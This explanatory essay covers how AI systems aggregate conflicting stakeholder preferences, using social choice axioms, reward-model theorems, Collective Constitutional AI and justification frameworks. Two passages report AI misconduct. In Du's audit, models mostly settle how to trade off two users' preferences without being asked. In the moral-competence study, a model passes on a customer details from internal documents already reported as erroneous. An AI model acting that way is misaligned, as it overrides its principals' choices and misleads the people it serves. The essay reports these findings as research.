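# Justifying how an AI system aggregated conflicting stakeholder preferences

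## Why a decision that combines people's preferences needs a justification

Preference aggregation turns several people's preferences into one decision. Social choice theory, which studies this process, developed around elections and committees, but AI developers now face the same task. They train chatbots on many people's judgments about which answers are better, or on written lists of principles, and the people behind them disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that training on such mixed judgments already aggregates them, but in an opaque or flawed way. Whatever the method, some people get a result they did not want. Justifying the decision means giving those people reasons to accept it.

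### Nine people and a chatbot

Suppose nine people have to settle how a chatbot should handle a disputed kind of request, say questions about picking locks. It could refuse (A), answer with a warning (B) or answer plainly (C). They report these rankings:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A (refuse) | B (warn) | C (answer plainly) |
| 3 | B (warn) | C (answer plainly) | A (refuse) |
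| 2 | C (answer plainly) | B (warn) | A (refuse) |

The nine people are the stakeholders, whose preferences the system should take into account. The table is their profile, the complete record of what every stakeholder reported. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any profile into a collective outcome. The voting literature calls it a voting rule when the outcome is a set of winners.

The plurality rule counts only first choices. A gets 4, B gets 3 and C gets 2, so the chatbot refuses. The Borda rule, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, also counts lower rankings. With m options, each person gives m−1 points to their first choice, m−2 to their second, and so on down to zero. A gets 8 points, B gets 4 + 6 + 2 = 12, and C gets 7, so the chatbot answers with a warning.

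Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, compared the options two at a time. B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2, so B is the Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each other option in one-to-one comparison. A loses to both B and C by 5 to 4, yet plurality elects it. Borda already knew of this defect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* ranks it as the most pervasive problem with the plurality rule.

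### What the losers can ask for

Suppose the developer uses the Borda rule, the chatbot answers with a warning, and the four people who wanted a refusal ask why. The developer could give them a trace of the computation, which is the rankings and the arithmetic that leads to the scores of 12, 8 and 7. They could then check that nobody miscounted.

An explanation of what drove the result goes further. All four of them put the warning second, and nobody put it last. Had the four put plain answering (C) second instead, it would have won with 11 points, against 8 each for A and B. So their own second choices kept the chatbot from answering plainly. This is informative, but one of the four can still reply that second choices shouldn't count at all. The Borda totals show why an option won under Borda, which is different from showing why anyone should pick it. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), a machine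 learning conference, encountered the same problem when they discussed a paper on explaining election results.

A justification has to close that gap with principles that the losers could accept. One candidate is that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each alternative. Five of the nine prefer the warning to refusal and seven prefer it to plain answering, so anyone who accepts this principle has to accept the warning (B), even if they have never heard of the Borda rule. A person who rejects the principle at least knows which claim to dispute.

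Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for automated decisions in general, between explanations, which describe how a decision came about, and justifications, which give reasons meant to make it acceptable. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that procedural fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing an algorithm's inner workings than on understanding why its decision is correct. In the chatbot case, nine people want different things, and there may be no fact about which decision is correct. A more modest aim is to make the decision acceptable to the people who lost, and this is the aim that social choice theory can help with.

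The difference matters most when someone wants to object. An outcome is contestable if the people it affects can bring a challenge that someone can check and that can change the outcome or the rule. Schmude et al. (2025) distinguish contestability, which lets people challenge and appeal, from explainability, which helps them understand. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) adds that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. With only the trace, the four can dispute the addition. If they also have the principle, they can dispute whether it is a good one and whether it leads to B.

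### The principles

Social choice theorists call such principles axioms. An axiom is a general principle that an aggregation rule may satisfy or violate. In *What's in an axiom?*, Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) warn that the word misleads people who know it from mathematics, because a logician's axiom is supposed to be obviously true, whereas a social choice theorist's is only supposed to be obviously desirable. Someone has to argue for it on ethical grounds, and others may reject it.

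The discussion below relies mainly on eight axioms. *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Boixel and Endriss, 2020) lists all of them except tops-only.

| Axiom | What it requires | A tiny case |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who reported which ranking. | Ann reports A>B>C and Ben reports B>A>C. If they swap rankings, the outcome stays the same. |
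| Neutrality | The rule treats all options alike, whatever their names. | A wins. If A and B trade places in everyone's ranking, B wins instead. |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers one option to another, the less preferred one does not win. | Ann and Ben both prefer B to C, so C does not win. |
| Faithfulness | If only one person votes, that person's first choice wins alone. | Only Ann votes, so A wins. |
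| Reinforcement | If two separate groups have winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups merge. | One group has A and B tied, another has B and C tied. Together they elect B. |
| Cancellation | If every one-to-one comparison is a tie, all options win together. | One person reports A>B>C and another C>B>A. All three options tie. |
| Tops-only | Only first choices affect the outcome. | The four who want refusal switch their second and third choices. The outcome stays the same. |
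| Condorcet principle | If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins alone. | In the nine-person profile, B wins. |

The axioms do not all favour the warning. Sekiguchi (2012), in *A characterization of the plurality rule*, proved that plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, faithfulness and tops-only. A stakeholder who holds those five principles therefore has a complete argument for refusal. The Borda rule also satisfies the first four, so the choice between these two rules depends on tops-only, which means deciding whether it should matter that the four people who want refusal would much rather see a warning than a plain answer. Plurality ignores that information. It's hard to see why a developer who had collected full rankings would want to ignore it, but a stakeholder who thinks that only first choices are firm enough to count isn't unreasonable.

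### Why "use the best rule" fails

Two theorems show that no rule has all the desirable properties, so the developer cannot avoid case-by-case argument by citing such a rule to defend every outcome.

The better known one is from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 asked which procedures for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking meet some modest-looking conditions. The procedure should work for any rankings people might report, and it should always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should agree. There should be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones. Finally, the collective order of two options should depend only on how people order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that no procedure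 meets all of these conditions when there are more than two options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014).

Familiar voting rules break different conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options can produce a cycle. If three people report A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. The Borda rule never cycles, but it violates independence. In the nine-person profile, B leads A by 12 points to 8. If the four people who want refusal move plain answering up to second place, A and B tie at 8, even though nobody has changed their mind about A versus B.

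Theorists have disagreed ever since about how much this matters. Some political theorists concluded that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others reply that the conditions are too demanding, and Arrow himself called them value judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists now read the theorem as a guide to trade-offs. The condition usually weakened is independence. Conitzer and colleagues say that avoiding dictators and vetoes requires this when people supply only rankings, and they note that a similar theorem covers rules that pick winners without ranking the rest.

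Even if we accept that trade-off, many rules remain, and they can elect different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give a profile of 23 voters and three options on which three well-known rules each elect a different option. The rules are Borda; instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places; and ranked pairs, which breaks a majority cycle at its narrowest victory. A developer free to choose among these rules after seeing that profile could make any of the three options win.

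The second theorem is closer to the chatbot case, because it sets two axioms from the table against each other. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that no rule for choosing winners can satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet principle once there are three or more options. The argument is short enough to follow in full in a nine-voter version that Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, present:

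1. Six people form a perfect cycle. Two report A>B>C, two report B>C>A and two report C>A>B. The rule has to elect something. Say A is among the winners (if it isn't, rename the options).
2. Three other people vote separately. Two report A>C>B and one reports C>A>B. A beats C by 2 to 1 and B by 3 to 0, so by the Condorcet principle A wins alone.
3. A has now won in both groups. By reinforcement, A must win when all nine vote together.
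4. Among all nine, however, C beats A by 5 to 4 and B by 5 to 4. By the Condorcet principle C must win alone, which contradicts step 3.

The conflict can arise with fewer than nine voters. Brandt and colleagues found by computer that eight are enough, or five if the rule must also satisfy anonymity and neutrality, so the problem affects small committees as well as large electorates.

Plurality and Borda both satisfy reinforcement, so each must sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner. For example, if two of five people rank A>B>C and the other three rank B>A>C, B>C>A and C>A>B respectively, then A is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals by 3 to 2. Yet A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so any rule that awards points by position gives them the same score. In the chatbot case, the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner, but the developer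 can't count on that next time.

Young and Levenglick found that Kemeny's rule, which picks the collective ranking closest overall to the individual ones, satisfies versions of both principles. But reinforcement then applies to whole rankings, so if two groups agree only on their first choice, the merged group may rank a different option first. This makes the result less useful to stakeholders who care about which option wins.

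### From defending rules to defending outcomes

Even when a set of axioms characterises an aggregation rule, citing them is a poor way to justify a single outcome. *Explainability in Social Choice* (Endriss, 2024) lists several problems with arguing from the axioms to the rule and then from the rule to the outcome. Few rules have such a characterisation, and some of those rest on unattractive axioms. Some appealing axioms are also incompatible with one another, as impossibility theorems show. The audience can hardly follow the mathematics, and the argument covers every possible profile of preferences when the people asking care about only one.

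Procaccia (2019) argues in *Axioms Should Explain Solutions* that axioms, which usually serve to persuade a designer or an authority to adopt a mechanism, should have the central role in real applications of helping to explain its outcomes to the participants. The model is Spliddit, a website for dividing rent and goods that Procaccia helped to design. Its rent division is envy-free, meaning that no housemate would rather have another's room at that room's price, and the site shows each user why. One sample message shows a user who values the master bedroom at $535 and got it for $290 that the gain is $245. The second-floor room would have brought the same gain, and the basement a loss of $490. With three subtractions, the user can check that neither of the other rooms would have been a better deal.

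Procaccia thinks voting has no justification as good. The Condorcet principle explains an outcome well, but only when a Condorcet winner exists. Reinforcement links several profiles, so using it means asking people to think about votes that never took place. RoboVote, a voting site that Procaccia also helped to launch, instead told users how many pairs of options the voters had probably misordered on average. Some users, including people choosing conference awards, wrote in to ask for more explanation. Procaccia has little evidence that better explanations make people more willing to accept an outcome. Spliddit had more than 124,000 users by April 2018, but that shows only that people use the site, and Procaccia admits that the rest of the evidence is anecdotal.

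Research on justifying particular outcomes has grown large enough that *Axiomatic Choice* (2025) counts using axioms to evaluate, explain or justify decisions as one of two main lines of AI work on axioms, alongside using them to make decisions. Boixel and Endriss work through an example in which two voters report A>B>C and one reports C>B>A. If one of the A>B>C voters voted alone, A would win, by faithfulness. The other two voters have exactly opposite rankings, so if only they voted, all three options would tie, by cancellation. A is the only option that wins in both of these elections, so by reinforcement it wins when all three people vote. The argument doesn't refer to any voting rule, and anyone who accepts the three axioms must accept its conclusion. However, it relies on two hypothetical elections, and Procaccia doubted that ordinary voters would follow this kind of reasoning.

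## How AI systems combine preferences, and which axioms they satisfy

Voting theory is easy to apply to the nine people with the chatbot because each of them ranked all the options. AI developers usually have scattered judgments about pairs of answers, votes on written statements, or predictions of what people would prefer. They use these to train a model, which then answers questions that nobody voted on. How much of the voting theory still applies, and what record remains for someone who wants to dispute the result, depend on how the developers combine preferences.

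### Reward models

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a numerical score, and then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring answer y to answer z depends only on their rewards, r(y) and r(z):

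P(y preferred to z) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer with a reward 1 point higher wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

The formula suits annotators who share one standard and sometimes make mistakes. When annotators hold different values, fitting the formula aggregates their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the result ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda rule.

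The lock-picking example shows why. Suppose each of the nine people compares all three pairs of answers, which makes 27 comparisons.

| Answer | Comparisons won | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (warn) | 5 against A + 7 against C = 12 | 12 | 0.62 |
| A (refuse) | 4 against B + 4 against C = 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C (answer plainly) | 5 against A + 2 against B = 7 | 7 | −0.15 |

(Only differences between rewards matter, so A's reward can be set to 0.) Wins and Borda scores agree because a person who ranks an answer above two others picks it twice, and the Borda rule awards it two points. When training reaches the best fit, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each answer equals the number it actually won. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by setting the derivative of the training loss to zero. With the rewards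 above, the formula predicts that the warning wins 65% of its nine comparisons with refusal and 68% of its nine with plain answering, which comes to 12 wins. Raising an answer's reward raises its predicted wins against every other answer, so an answer with more wins must get a higher reward.

The warning ranks first, refusal second and plain answering third, even though five of the nine people prefer a plain answer to a refusal. A developer can swap the last two without noticing, through a step that looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. The warning then wins both of its contests, plain answering wins one and refusal wins none. Ranking options by how many majority contests they win is the Copeland rule, so this step changes the voting rule.

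The match with Borda is exact only if each answer can receive any reward and the developer knows how the whole population would judge every pair. Even then, the result depends on which answers are in the pool. Suppose the pool also contains two reworded refusals, and everyone ranks them directly behind the original. The original refusal then gets 26 points and the warning gets 22, so the refusal receives the highest reward although nobody has changed their mind. Near-copies like these are common because developers sample the candidate answers from a language model that tends to repeat itself. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, which requires someone to define "close".

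What remains at the end is a pile of comparisons and a score for each answer. Developers pool the comparisons anonymously, so the reward model has no information about who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influenced the judgments but is missing from the model's input. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little and the poorer students lose a lot, but the comparisons record only which answer people preferred, not how much it mattered to them. (Annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences, as in any Borda vote.)

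Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the two halves were combined. The method can therefore reveal disagreement behind a score, but not who disagreed or why.

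### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda rule satisfies the Pareto principle, so reward training does too in the idealised setting. An actual reward model also has to score answers that no annotator has seen. It computes each score from features of the answer, so adjusting one answer's score shifts the others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest model of this kind, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the features. They checked it against two axioms for rankings:

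- **Pareto optimality:** the Pareto principle applied to rewards, so that a unanimously preferred answer scores higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to express that ranking, then the model produces it.

For the nine people, the ranking that agrees with every majority is warning, plain answer, refusal. The rewards in the table give a different ranking, so they violate pairwise majority consistency. Ge and colleagues proved that training a linear reward model violates both axioms on some preference profiles. The proof covers Bradley–Terry training and a broad class of alternatives. It assumes that every annotator ranks every answer, so more data would not help.

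A reward fitted to annotators' preferences can overrule a unanimous preference, which no standard voting rule does. Suppose each answer has two features, x and y. One group of annotators wants x + y to be high, and another wants x to be low. They disagree about most pairs, and Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that, with suitable group sizes, the best overall fit is very nearly to reward x and ignore y. Now suppose an answer has a near-copy whose x is 0.01 lower and whose y is 0.02 higher. The first group prefers the copy because x + y is higher, and the second prefers it because x is lower, but the copy gets a lower score because the reward follows x. Ranking two such similar answers wrongly barely worsens the overall fit, so the disputed pairs, whose answers differ more, determine the result. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy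 (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the original proof, but the theorem still holds after the correction.

Hollender and Kraiczy accept that hundreds of annotators will hardly ever agree unanimously, so violating Pareto optimality might seem harmless. They suggest treating written principles as the voters instead. If the principles are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer may well do better on all three, and a reward model that scores it lower is hard to defend. They also proved that richer models can still fail, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. Changing the data looks more promising. If the compared answers differ from each other in all directions equally often and by equal amounts, a linear reward model can satisfy Pareto optimality, though it may still violate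 pairwise majority consistency. Real datasets aren't that evenly balanced, but developers do choose which pairs to show annotators.

Ge and colleagues instead designed a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining answers in order of how many majority contests they win, and picks the first one that a linear reward model could place there without contradicting a unanimous preference or the positions already filled. This would suit a justification well because every position comes with a reason. However, the guarantee assumes that a linear reward model could reproduce each annotator's own ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption and calculate how far the rewards must depart from linearity for the axioms to hold. These departures are specific to individual answers and cannot carry over to new ones, so the researchers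 also train a purely linear model to keep violations low. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, this model produced 16.12% fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry training, so most of the violations remained.

These theorems all prove that bad profiles exist. No one yet knows how often commercial reward models overrule a majority or a unanimous preference, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

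### A constitution from public votes

Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, steers a model with a written list of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, asked members of the public to supply the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

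The team scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, rather than by how many participants agreed with it. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how similarly they vote, and here it found two. Group-aware consensus is the share of one group that agrees with the statement multiplied by the share of the other group that does. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. If 99% and 60% agree, the score is only 0.59, even if the first group is so large that more than 90% of all participants agree.

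To protect small groups from being outvoted, the score makes their members' votes count for more. If the groups had 800 and 200 members, one more agreeing vote would raise the larger group's share by an eighth of a percentage point and the smaller group's by half a point. The score still satisfies anonymity, because it makes no difference who cast which set of votes. But if a member of the larger group asks why a popular statement failed, the organisers can't say that every vote had the same effect. They would have to explain that they wanted agreement across groups, which is a principle people can dispute.

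Huang and colleagues added the top-scoring statements to the constitution until it contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution. They matched the number to make training more likely to work and to allow a fair comparison between the two constitutions. This put the threshold at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would have just missed, with a score of 0.72. They acknowledge that no threshold was the "true" one.

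Participants decided what to submit and how to vote. Staff settled the following without a vote:

| Step | What staff decided |
|---|---|
| Recruiting | To sample U.S. adults by age, gender, income and geography, and to leave out people who had no familiarity with generative AI |
| Starting the discussion | Which 21 example statements to show first, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution |
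| Moderating | Which statements to remove as duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or unclear, and which to reword |
| Scoring | To use group-aware consensus and Polis's standard way of forming groups |
| Selecting | To stop at 95 ideas, and what counted as one idea (two people split up the statements by hand) |
| Merging and editing | How to combine overlapping statements and turn them into principles that the training method could use |
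| Training | Not to give principles with more support more weight |

Participants probably lost the most influence during moderation, which left only 275 statements. Many of the others were presumably duplicates or nonsense, but the team also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because changing a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. That is a sensible reason, but it meant participants never got to vote on the statement. The example statements matter less, since Huang and colleagues think only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them.

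The team then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions in a test of stereotypes, and the two did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. CIP calls this a success. The results are good reason to think that public input doesn't ruin a model, but they give a participant who opposed a principle no reason to accept it. That participant could recalculate the score, because Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code. It would be much harder to check how the constitution affected the model, because the team had no direct measure of how closely the model follows its principles.

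### Virtual democracy

A system that makes decisions all day cannot hold a vote on each one. Virtual democracy predicts stakeholders' votes instead. Each stakeholder answers some questions, and a program learns that person's preferences from the answers. For every new case, the system predicts how each stakeholder would vote and combines the predicted votes into a decision.

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues presented in 2019, combined stakeholders' preferences for a food-donation service. The service has to choose which organisation receives each donation of surplus food. The nearest one is the most efficient choice, but one further away may need the food more. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's employees each built a model of their own views about this trade-off. For each donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines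 the rankings into a recommendation. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

Of the methods here, this one leaves the record closest to what voting theory assumes. Every decision comes with a complete profile and a known rule, so all the axioms apply as they would in an election. But the votes are predicted, and the people in the profile never cast them. Suppose the developer of the lock-picking chatbot had used a program to predict the nine rankings, and its only mistake was to swap the second and third choices of three of the four people who want a refusal. Plain answering would then get 10 points, the warning 9 and refusal 8. Anyone could verify the arithmetic, and the Condorcet principle would support the same result, since plain answering would beat both alternatives by 5 to 4. The argument would be valid, but its conclusion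 would be wrong because the warning wins under the nine people's real rankings. Each person would need to see their own predicted ranking to catch the error.

### A language model as arbiter

People can also hand the whole problem to a language model. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, examined what happens then, using 2,000 cases in which two users had each rated five options. Half of the cases used random ratings and half used real film ratings. In 600 cases of each kind, two standard rules disagreed. One picks the option with the highest total rating. The other picks the option whose lower rating is highest, so that neither user ends up very unhappy. In one case, the users rated the options like this:

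| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, 10, but the first user hardly wants it. Option D totals only 8 but gives each user a 4.

Du put every case to three models with three different requests, which produced 18,000 responses. In the first request, the user only asked for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences and, if reasonable approaches led to different choices, to ask the user. In the third, the user authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach and explain it briefly.

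The models can leave the decision to the user, but they rarely do so unless asked. When the two rules disagreed, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to the plain request by committing to one option in 93.3% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.9% and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 96.1%. When users kept the choice, only one of 3,600 responses committed, and nearly all the others explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When users delegated the choice, the models always committed.

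The models also decided differently. This is how often they chose the option with the highest total, as a percentage of the cases in which they committed:

| Model | Random ratings, plain request | Random ratings, delegated | Film ratings, plain request | Film ratings, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

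The differences aren't due to a lack of ability, because the models picked the right option in all 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to use. Individual models were also inconsistent. Repeating an identical prompt changed the chosen option in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10.0% for Qwen.

That inconsistency makes the result hard to justify. A model that picks C now and D a minute later from the same ratings is not applying a fixed aggregation rule. It may justify C as the option with the highest combined rating, which is true, but it could still use a different criterion next time. Du also warns that a choice matching a rule doesn't prove that the model followed it. The audit covers only pairs of users with numerical ratings and a single exchange. Larger groups that state their wishes in ordinary language would leave the model even more to decide.

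### Measuring how far a system satisfies an axiom

Even if a system satisfies no axiom perfectly, we can count how often it complies with each one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for whole AI systems. It represents a system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the prompt, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. For a fixed prompt, this function has the same form as a voting rule.

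Some axioms are weaker in this setting than they look. A chatbot that ignores everybody satisfies anonymity, since it treats all stakeholders alike. Bachmann and colleagues are therefore more interested in participation, the requirement that stating your preferences never leads to an output you like less than if you had stayed silent. A tester can run the system with and without each stakeholder's input on many prompts and count the failures. The Pareto principle is harder to test because nobody can check every possible output, so the researchers suggest comparing the output with what the system produces when it ignores stakeholder input. If everyone prefers the output that ignores their input, collecting their preferences has made things worse. The researchers have not yet measured any system this way, and the results would depend heavily on the choice of test prompts.

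Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did take measurements, though of a somewhat different set of conditions. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, through three simulated dilemmas. In one, a model that monitors an industrial site has to decide whether to stop a chemical leak before the lawyers have finished their review. A model does well if:

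- its decision stays the same when the wording changes,
- its decisions shift in only one direction as the stakes rise,
- repeated runs give the same decision, and
- it avoids an option when every stakeholder prefers another one that the rules allow.

No model met all four conditions in all three dilemmas. Rewording a scenario changed how often one model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. The last condition is a form of the Pareto principle. Its score is 2c − 1, where c is the share of trials in which the model takes the option that everyone prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43 in a dilemma about a financial company's privacy policy, so it took the option everyone preferred only about 72% of the time. It still gave the customer details from internal documents after the legal team had reported errors in them and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

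Scores like these can help people decide whether to let a system make decisions for them, but they are much less useful for justifying a particular decision. An argument from an axiom is convincing because the axiom allows no exceptions, whereas a model that respects unanimous preferences in 95% of tests may have failed to do so in the disputed case.

### Policies and sets of principles

The nine people wanted one option to win, but RLHF produces a policy, which gives every possible answer some probability. In theory, the trained chatbot's probability for an answer is proportional to its probability before this training multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β controls how strongly rewards count. Suppose that before this training the chatbot was equally likely to refuse, warn or answer plainly. With the rewards from the lock-picking example and β = 1, it warns half the time, refuses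 27% of the time and answers plainly 23% of the time. With β = 10, it warns more than 99% of the time. The people who wanted a refusal lose far more when β = 10, even though the annotators' judgments are the same in both cases and none of them voted on β.

A mixture can also be the fairest result. When majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier case of three people with three different first choices, any single winner looks arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues describe a method called maximal lotteries, which chooses probabilities such that no other mixture would beat them in an average majority comparison. In the three-person case, it gives each option a probability of one third. This policy is easy to defend, but a user sees only one answer, and someone who got the answer they liked least may not be satisfied to learn that their first choice had a one-in-three chance.

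Other developers want the mix of a model's answers to match the mix of opinions in the population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how such a match can mislead. Suppose two equally large groups support an option at rates of 80% and 20%, and a model reverses the two rates. Overall support is 50% either way, so the model matches the population's overall rate while misrepresenting both groups.

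Sets of principles raise a different problem because people vote on each principle separately. Two of the example statements on Polis were that the AI should protect free speech even when content is potentially offensive, and that it should not say racist or sexist things. A participant could agree with both. No vote settled which should prevail when they conflict, so the priority is decided during training, in a way that a justification can't easily account for.

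It's also unclear what a fair set would be. Bachmann and colleagues point to proportionality, the idea that a group with 30% of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 30% of the decisions. Group-aware consensus instead favours statements that both groups already accept, so a minority can block principles but can't get any of its own adopted. Both approaches are defensible, but the Condorcet principle and the other single-winner axioms don't help to choose between them.

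### When most people vote on very little

An argument from axioms starts with a profile of everyone's preferences, but in practice most of that profile is missing. The 1,002 Polis participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, and 275 statements survived moderation, so each statement received at most about 139 votes on average. If those votes split evenly between the two opinion groups, each group's agreement rate is based on about 70 people. An agreement rate of 85% then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the combined score has a standard error of about 0.05. The median score of 0.70 was within one standard error of the 0.723 threshold, so chance probably decided whether many statements passed.

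Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. If each annotator judges only one pair, an even split looks the same in the pooled data whether nobody cares much or two camps care intensely. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the spread of preferences if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. Majorities are also reasonably easy to estimate from a sample, but unanimity is harder to establish because a single dissenter outside the sample is enough to break it. Arguments from the Pareto principle are therefore weak here.

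Ge and colleagues suggest inferring each person's complete ranking from the few comparisons they made, as virtual democracy does. This makes the axioms usable again, but a person who loses can object that they never held the preferences the argument relies on.

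## What an axiomatic justification is

Even if the nine people's rankings are complete and accurate, the developer still has to use them to justify an answer, in steps that someone who lost can check. Computer scientists worked out such justifications first for the Borda rule and then for outcomes in general.

### Chains of axioms for the Borda rule

In *Arguing about Voting Rules*, Cailloux and Endriss (2016) wanted people without mathematical training to be able to argue about election results. They imagined a program that shows a user a few small elections, asks whether the user agrees with each result, and then combines the results into the election in dispute. If the user rejects a step, the program can try another argument for the same winner. It can also give an argument for a different winner on request.

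They rewrote each axiom as a list of statements about particular profiles, such as "if these options win in this profile, those options win in that one". A proof is a chain of statements in which each step follows by elementary logic. Their algorithm produces such a proof for the Borda winners of any profile. It starts from small profiles whose results are hard to dispute. For example, if two voters put the same options on top but in opposite orders, and also reverse each other's order below that, the top options should tie. The algorithm adds up such profiles until every comparison between two options has the same margin as in several copies of the real profile. Cancellation and reinforcement then imply the same result for the real profile.

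These chains get long. Cailloux and Endriss's example, with two voters and four options, takes 16 steps. For the nine people and the chatbot, the algorithm would use an imaginary electorate of 79 to reach the warning.

### The definition

Boixel and Endriss generalised the idea so that it no longer depends on any particular rule. They start from a profile R, an outcome W (the set of winners to be justified) and a corpus K of all the axioms that justifications for a given audience may use.

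They also need axiom instances, which are axioms applied to particular profiles, people and options. Boixel and de Haan note in *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions* that axioms generally have the form "for every object, if a condition holds, then a restriction applies". Filling in a specific object gives an instance. For example, the Pareto principle covers all profiles and all pairs of options, and one of its instances is "in this profile, if everyone prefers B to C, then C does not win".

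A justification of W then consists of a normative basis N, which is a set of axioms, and an explanation E, which is a set of instances. The pair has to meet four conditions:

- **Explanatoriness:** F(R) = W for every voting rule F that satisfies all of E, but not for every rule that satisfies only a proper subset of E. In words, the instances force the outcome, and none of them is superfluous.
- **Relevance:** every member of E is an instance of some axiom in N.
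- **Adequacy:** N ⊆ K, so the basis contains only axioms from the corpus.
- **Nontriviality:** at least one voting rule satisfies every axiom in N.

Dropping any of these requirements would allow bad arguments. If the instances didn't have to force the outcome, the developer could cite the Pareto principle in favour of any answer, since it rules out nothing in the nine-person profile. If superfluous instances were allowed, the developer could pad the argument with principles it doesn't need, and a stakeholder might waste effort disputing them. Without relevance, the explanation could just assert that the warning wins, while the basis listed admirable principles unconnected to that assertion.

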